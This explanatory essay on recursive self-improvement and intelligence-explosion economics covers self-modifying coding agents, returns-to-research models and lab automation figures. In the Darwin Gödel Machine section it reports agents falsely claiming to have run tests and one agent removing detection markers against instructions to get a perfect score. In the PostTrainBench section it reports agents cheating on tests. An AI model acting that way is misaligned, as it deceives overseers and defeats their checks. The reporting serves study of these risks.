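The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team used its tools to develop better ones, as UberTool would. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

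Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that a tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a later post he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the others, because a city works well by getting many details right, and he expected the same of minds.

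Hall made a related argument in the Foresight Institute essay about 30,000 AI researchers. He reasoned that if programs could easily improve code, people would build the same techniques into tools for human programmers, whose productivity would rise dramatically. In 2009 he saw only steady progress. The test was sensible, but its result is out of date because AI agents now write a good deal of code.

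Engelbart's case also has a simpler explanation, which is the same limit that applied to chip engineers. If writing, filing and finding documents took up a fifth of his team's time, tools that did this work instantly would make the team only 25% more productive, and people would still think up the next tool at their usual speed.

### Changing the part that does the improving

Replying to this last step, Yudkowsky argued, as he had in 1998, that past progress had come from minds that stayed the same. People had accumulated knowledge and methods for finding more of it, such as science, but by his account the brain's design had been roughly constant for the last ten thousand years. Engelbart's tools didn't change that design either.

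A program could rewrite the algorithms it uses to think. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that has to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. It looks like an ordinary programming problem, except that the system uses such an algorithm itself. If the system finds a better one, it can install it and work on the next problem with an improved memory.

Hanson answered that any new thing can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features one emphasises, and that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow. Yudkowsky thought that applying old trends to a feedback loop that wasn't present in them was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

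Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stall or to improve explosively. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they should. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, stalls after one round. It can process its own code and might become 50% faster, but running it again brings no further gain. EURISKO managed several rounds of improvement before it stalled.

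In the formula dA/dt = kA^p, only p = 1 gives a constant doubling time, but values of p near 1 give similar growth over a limited range. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 7.5 years at p = 1.1, 10 years at p = 1 and 14 years at p = 0.9. Yudkowsky's argument about pace is stronger, since even exponential growth can be far too fast for people to follow, or too slow for them to notice.

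Hanson also used EURISKO against Yudkowsky, who had called it possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat had concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If that is right, a better design alone won't help much. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's entries were not knowledge at all. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without the animal knowing anything about France.

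Later developments partly support both Lenat and Yudkowsky. Large language models became useful after training on enormous amounts of text, which fits Lenat's belief that knowledge was the bottleneck. But as Yudkowsky would have expected, they acquired this knowledge by learning, not from entries written by hand. Recent self-modifying programs use such models to propose their changes.

### The first nuclear reactor

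Yudkowsky illustrated how feedback can either die out or take off with the reactor that Enrico Fermi and his team built from uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in 1942. Neutrons from one fission can split more atoms, but some escape first or are absorbed by other materials. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. (This k is different from the constant in the growth formula.) The table starts with 1,000 fissions.

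| k | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9994 | 942 | 549 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.0006 | 1,062 | 1,822 | about 403,000 |

A difference of about a tenth of a percent in k determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. Even above the threshold, though, it grows only exponentially, because k is the same in every round. However large the reaction becomes, each round in the bottom row is 0.06% larger than the last.

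Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006 on 2 December. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the reactor's activity doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Fourteen doublings increase activity about 16,000-fold.

The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the late neutrons limited how fast it could grow. If the prompt neutrons, which are released during fission itself, had given k = 1.0006 on their own, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the reaction well enough to predict which layer of bricks would take it past the threshold. He had rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and his team pulled one out a little at a time.

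During these steps the activity rose and levelled off several times before it kept climbing. Feedback below the threshold still multiplies outside input. At k = 0.9, each outside neutron that causes a fission starts a chain of ten fissions on average, and at k = 0.99 a chain of a hundred. Similarly, a self-improving program could look impressive because it multiplies the improvements people keep adding. EURISKO, which Lenat tended every morning, may have been an example.

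The comparison fails in one important respect, because k can change as a program improves. It falls if the easiest improvements come first, as Hanson suspected. It rises if each improvement makes the program better at finding others, and growth can then become faster than exponential. Experiments therefore need to measure how the gains change from round to round, not just whether the program improved.

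### Agents that edit their own code

Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Self-Taught Optimizer*. They wrote a short program that prompts a language model to improve a piece of code, and then had the program improve itself. Successive versions became better improvers on average when the language model was GPT-4, but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. Whether the program got better or worse therefore depended on the language model, which stayed the same throughout each run.

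Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a larger program in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang's program instead tried changes and tested them. It was a coding agent, a language model with software that let it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent could rewrite all of this software but not the model, which in the main experiment was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program stored working versions in an archive, and any of them could become the parent of a new one.

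After 80 rounds, the best version scored 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Gains on SWE-bench averaged less than half a percentage point per round, and they came irregularly, without visibly speeding up.

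In a second run, the original agent made all the changes, so earlier improvements could not help it make later ones. The best score was 39%. The fixed agent therefore gained 19 points, and self-modification added another 11. This is direct evidence of positive feedback, but at about $22,000 each, the runs were too expensive to repeat often enough to rule out luck. In a third run, without the archive, the score reached only 23%. Much of the progress therefore depended on the researchers' rule for keeping and choosing versions, which the agent could not change.

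Percentages on a fixed test are also a poor way to detect acceleration, because they can't go above 100. The agent's odds of solving a problem improved from 4 to 1 against to even, which is two doublings in 80 rounds. Since the model never changed, better software could at most bring out abilities the model already had. The experiment can't show whether gains would continue if each new agent also trained a better model.

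The researchers ran into a version of Lenat's problem with H59. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, so the team added markers to the agent's output that would reveal false claims, and rewarded versions that scored well. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Yudkowsky had noted that uranium bricks, unlike an AI system, will not push the cadmium rod back out. The agent did something similar without any general plan to escape control, because removing the markers raised its score.

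A better coding agent is not always better at improving coding agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wenyi Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's own test score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Their program got better results by choosing which agents to modify based on how well those agents' descendants had done. This complicates Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that greater ability brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design successors.

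In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and other colleagues also let the agent edit the instructions and code it used to produce new versions of itself. Agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. After being developed on paper review and robot training, the improved procedure also produced better agents for grading mathematics than the original procedure did. On Polyglot, however, the gain was about the same size as before, from about 8% to 27%. The underlying models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Rewriting the improver therefore helped somewhat, unlike EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its control procedure, but it did not produce runaway growth.

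### Rewriting the machinery of training

A loop that leaves the model alone will presumably run out of useful changes. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found unnecessary bits in a chip circuit, works on software that helps to train and run the models it depends on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) report several gains from it in *AlphaEvolve*:

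- A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made that part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.
- The work on matrix multiplication took days, where engineers would have needed months.

The second gain forms a feedback loop, because Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini. It also shows a bottleneck. Since a 23% speed-up in this part of the job saved only 1% of the total training time, the part took up only about 5% of that time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

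Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months, because a better AlphaEvolve depends on the next Gemini. This delay slows the loop much as delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% three times a year, training would become twice as fast in about 23 years. Even that slow exponential growth assumes that the savings keep coming. The paper describes only one cycle, so it doesn't show whether the next saving was larger or smaller, or whether a Gemini trained in less time was any better at finding it.

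Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a much smaller version of the experiment in March 2026. His program, autoresearch, has a coding agent alter the training code of a small language model, train the model for five minutes, and keep the change if the model predicts text better. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That averages about 0.6% per successful change, even smaller than the steps of Hanson's imaginary engineer, but these changes took days rather than years.

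The changes didn't make the agent better at research. The agent was a much larger model than the one it improved, which was far too small to take over the work. To complete the feedback loop, the same changes would have to help train a model as capable as the agent, and one such training run takes far longer than five minutes.

In *PostTrainBench*, Ben Rank and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom by letting them choose their own data and methods. Each agent had ten hours on a single processor to train a small model that had only learned to predict text to do well on a particular test. The best agent reached an average of 23%, compared with 51% for the versions of the same models that their makers had trained to follow instructions. On one test of using software tools, an agent reached 89% and the makers' version 67%. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions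 or downloading a finished model. Agents newer than those tested in early 2026 may well do better. But each agent had only one attempt and was training a different model from its own, so the experiment measures one part of the loop and not how its gains would accumulate.

A model can also help to change itself directly. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model reads a passage, writes notes on it, and trains on the notes. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and the researchers use the results to train it to write more useful notes. After two rounds, its accuracy had risen from about 33% to 47%, slightly higher than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds brought smaller gains. When the model trained on one passage after another, it also began to forget the earlier ones. The model had learned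 to write better notes, but the researchers had designed the training method, and the model had no way to improve it.

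## Estimates of the feedback in AI software research

Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own tools but not the model they run on. A laboratory that had automated all its algorithm research would have a broader feedback loop. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would look for even better algorithms. This loop could run much faster than one that depends on new hardware, because nobody would have to build a chip factory between rounds. Several economists have modelled this loop, and some have tried to measure whether it is strong enough to accelerate.

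### How better algorithms become more researchers

Several of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In AI research, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The two exponents describe effects that hold research back:

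- λ measures how well researchers work side by side. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.4 they make it only 32% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work and spend time coordinating.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.32, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 20%.

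With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent p is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential. A field that relies on people can keep up its pace only by hiring more of them. AI researchers, however, become more numerous whenever the software becomes more efficient. If C is the computing power that runs them, then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is now 1 + λ − β. If the laboratory gets no more chips, C is constant, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β.

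Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling A divides it by 2^β. The two effects cancel when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of researchers, so r is the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of research effort can sustain. Each doubling takes less time than the last only when r is above 1, which is also the test for acceleration in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

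*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which makes r 1.25. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which raises the growth rate of efficiency by 32%. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which cuts that higher rate by 20%, leaving it almost 6% above where it started. If r is 0.825 instead, with the same λ, the harder ideas cut the higher rate by 29%, leaving it about 6% below where it started.

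The table shows what these values of r imply if the first doubling takes a year, which is close to the pace *GATE* assumes for current software. In the last column, automation also multiplies the research effort by ten on the first day.

| r | λ | β | p | Ten doublings take | Ten doublings after a tenfold jump in research effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 7.9 years | 3.1 years |
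| 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.8 years | 7 months |
| 0.825 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 13 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.825 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 21 years | 2.1 years |

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but the rate of growth also depends on λ and the size of the initial jump. If researchers work well in parallel, software with an r of 0.825 improves a thousandfold about two years after the jump, whereas software with an r of 1.25 takes three years if they work badly in parallel. Proving that r was 0.825 would therefore rule out a mathematical singularity in this model, but it would not show that progress would be slow.

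The model also leaves out changes in the researchers' intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because it only increases the number of researchers of a given ability. Real progress could be faster, because a laboratory could also use the research to make each AI system more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists.

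### Measuring r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, which suggests an r of about 0.27. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied more careful statistical methods to the same data and got a similar figure, then estimated r for software.

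One of their cases is Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They converted its gains in Elo points into the increase in computing speed that would have improved its play equally. On this scale, about 99 Elo points equal one doubling of efficiency. The conversion avoids a problem with the chess figures that Thorstad relied on, because a program that plays equally well on half the computing power is twice as efficient in the sense that matters for the feedback loop.

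| Type of software | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. SAT solvers, which try to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, are the only programs whose whole range lies above 1. The ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints) are compatible with either acceleration or slowdown. None of the five is a large language model. *GATE* takes 1.25 as a typical value from this work but lets β vary by about a factor of ten. If that range is centred on 0.32, r could range from about 0.4 to 4.

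Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of such estimates. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrower group often grows faster when a field is new. If efficiency doubles ten times while the number of specialists doubles twelve times and the wider field doubles five times, r is 0.83 when counting only the specialists and 2 when counting the wider field.

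Estimating λ and β separately is even harder. In the American data, productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 66 annual observations carry about as much information on the two exponents as three independent ones would. The data can therefore give a reasonable value for r while leaving the speed of an explosion almost undetermined. They are even compatible, at the usual level of statistical significance, with λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. That seems unlikely, but for reasons that come from outside the data.

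Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field had grown, and concluded that the software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. They thought the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without more chips.

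Estimates of r based on the number of researchers are probably too high, because laboratories also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments. If software efficiency doubled five times while the number of researchers doubled four times, r would appear to be 1.25. But if the extra experiments accounted for a third of the progress, the researchers' own contribution would imply an r of only 0.83. The lower figure applies to a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips.

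### Linking software to other kinds of research

Laboratories could also use AI to research problems besides software, which would strengthen the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

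In the figures behind Thorstad's 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r for chips was about 5. Suppose that AI systems do all software research but only 5% of chip research, and that doubling their labour has 5% of the effect on chip research that doubling all chip research labour would have. The chip loop then adds 5% of 5, or 0.25, to the r of the software loop. Software with an r of 0.825 would not accelerate by itself, but the chip loop would raise the total to 1.075, just above the threshold of 1.

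These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that a laboratory can use better chips as soon as somebody designs them. The r of 5 is also doubtful, because critics whom Erdil and colleagues cite found that the results for Moore's law depend heavily on which researchers one counts. Still, the example shows why an r below 1 for software would not settle the question for AI research as a whole.

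In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. This result follows from the model's equations, so it depends on the same uncertain returns to research and on how bottlenecks behave. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI systems take over further tasks quickly enough.

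### Research also needs experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is a version of More's, that researchers must wait for experiments. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes computing power, and adding researchers does not add computing power. If their laboratory gets no additional chips, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

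How serious this is depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, in which case the scarcer one limits progress.

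The table shows how much effective research effort grows when labour increases but computing power for experiments does not. The two inputs have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, and research effort can never more than double. If computing power had a weight of one-tenth instead of a half, the limit would be ten. When σ is below 1, the loop can produce explosive growth only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion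 without AI. At σ = 1, explosive growth is possible but harder, and with equal weights r must exceed 2. Above σ = 1, the ordinary threshold of r = 1 applies.

One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

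A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ so much because computing power became cheaper per unit while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive, even relative to wages.

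The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. A press report put OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

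Another difficulty is that the companies were giving each researcher more and more computing power, whereas full automation on a fixed stock of chips would give each researcher less and less. Even a reliable σ for the past decade might therefore be of little use for predicting what happens when a thousand researchers compete for each experiment.

People who expect an explosion reply that better thinking would let researchers learn more from the same chips. They could choose their experiments more carefully, design them better, or test an idea on a small model first. If they could predict the results of a large experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed ability of this kind gives only a one-time gain, and human researchers already have some of it. For the feedback to continue, AI researchers would have to become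 steadily better at learning from small experiments. This seems possible, but the estimates of σ don't show whether it would happen.

The reply based on further automation addresses a different shortage, that of human labour. By Amdahl's law, if better AI systems reduce the share of research that needs people from a tenth to a hundredth, the largest possible speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies this effect by separating improvements that let AI systems do more research per unit of computing power from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. Its model explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which automating the last human tasks would not relieve.

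*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible shortages, including training data and the computing power that runs the AI researchers. A chip cannot run an AI researcher and train a test model at the same time, so a laboratory would have to divide its chips between the two. The C in the equation L = CA is therefore smaller than the laboratory's full stock of chips.

### How many researchers can work at once?

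Even with plenty of chips, a constant λ may be too optimistic. If λ stayed at 0.4, a laboratory could make progress ten times as fast with 316 times as many researchers, a thousand times as fast with about 32 million times as many, and so on without limit. Phil Trammell, who heads economics at the research institute Epoch AI, calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

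In Trammell's model, useful research effort cannot exceed what current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises this limit, and faster chips shorten experiments whose steps must run in sequence. But improving these tools also takes research. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the feedback loop works as before. If it rises more slowly, growth may still explode later, or may settle into a faster exponential.

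With the values from *GATE*, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, p is 1.08, only slightly above 1. If the number of researchers who can usefully work at once doubles only nine times for every ten doublings of A, p falls to 1.04. If it doubles eight times, p is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. When this number grows more slowly than A, an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out if the other inputs are fixed.

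Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their results. He sees this as a large one-time gain. The copies' similarity is also a weakness, as in the argument about the company staffed by Avas. Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

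His proposed experiment would help separate λ from β, which has long been difficult. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Every group would start with the same easy and hard ideas still to find, so differences between groups would mostly reflect how well the agents worked in parallel.

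### The time one round takes

In all the equations so far, a better algorithm produces more researchers as soon as somebody discovers it. In practice, a laboratory has to test the algorithm, often train a new model with it, and deploy that model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, changes the mathematics more than one might expect.

Suppose that A starts at 1, each round of the loop takes six months, and each round adds A² to A. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. By then, each doubling takes little more than two weeks. But A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, A reaches infinity after six months, when it would only have doubled in the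 real process.

As long as the generation time stays above some minimum, no amount of improvement per round can produce a mathematical singularity. The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. As with doubling times, making each round half as long as the last is fast enough, but rounds of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on are not. If the rounds shrink fast enough, A reaches infinity in a finite time even if each round only adds 1 to it.

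Once the loop has a minimum length, growth is therefore normally faster than exponential but without a mathematical singularity. Continuous equations also allow such growth, but only in a narrow range of cases, such as dA/dt = A log A. In Ord's example of how this might arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Log A then grows exponentially, so A grows double exponentially, as in Kurzweil's preferred model. A little duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would prevent this.

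Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, though he does not estimate the minimum. Generation times vary widely across AI development. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to design, a better way of training large models takes months, and an agent can rewrite its supporting software in seconds. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research.

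Better software could shorten training, a possibility that Eth and Davidson considered. The generation time would fall if a laboratory used this gain to finish the same training run sooner, but not if it trained a larger model in the same time. A laboratory under pressure to have the best model may well train the larger one.

A minimum generation time can still allow a great deal of growth. Suppose each round makes A 20% larger, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Reaching that minimum takes a little over four years, during which A grows about 22-fold. After that, A grows exponentially, multiplying by almost nine each year, compared with growth of 44% a year at the start. If the minimum were three months instead, A would eventually only about double each year, so an estimate of the minimum would be useful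 even to people who don't believe in a mathematical singularity.

Measuring r cannot establish whether a process has a mathematical singularity, because that depends on how the process behaves at every level of A, and any measurement covers only a limited range. An r of 1.3 today might fall below 1 after a few more doublings, and an r of 0.9 might rise as AI systems took over more of the work. Ord treats a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

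## AI laboratories that automate their own research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. Most of these figures describe either the share of the work that AI does or the time it saves on a particular task. The strength of the feedback loop depends instead on how much faster AI systems improve as a result. Suppose that writing code used to take a third of researchers' time and an AI system now does all of it instantly. Research would then go only 1.5 times as fast as before.

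### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but this isn't time saved, because Anthropic would never have spent it on the fixes.

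Anthropic also gives each new model the same timed exercise of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve, for instance, sped up one part of Gemini's training but barely shortened the training overall.

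Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments at which a colleague had chosen a poor next step in an investigation, then asked various Claude models to suggest one based on the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen a good next step, the models won only about 20%. Claude therefore looks useful as a second opinion when a researcher has chosen badly, but somebody still has to recognise the bad choice.

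In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

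OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

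In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

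The same index could go with very different effects on the pace of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and changed nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also halved the time the collaborative work takes, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. If many of the tasks Claude leads are extra ones, like the 800 fixes, the gain could be smaller than either figure.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much automation actually takes place. One of the measures they propose is capital's share of research spending. If AI is replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to computers. The same shift would occur if laboratories ran larger experiments, so this measure would also need to be used alongside others.

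### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

The best outside evidence on overall progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

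METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

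Anthropic's recent estimates of the speed-up were lower than METR's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company had estimated 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

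Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates for their own work. In informal polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

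A twelvefold gain for individual employees, if they are right about it, is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.8 if AI makes employees 12 times as fast at just under half of the work that limits progress and leaves their speed on the rest unchanged. If they were only 6 times as fast at that half, the speed-up would be about 1.7, so going from 6 to 12 times raises the overall pace by only about 7%.

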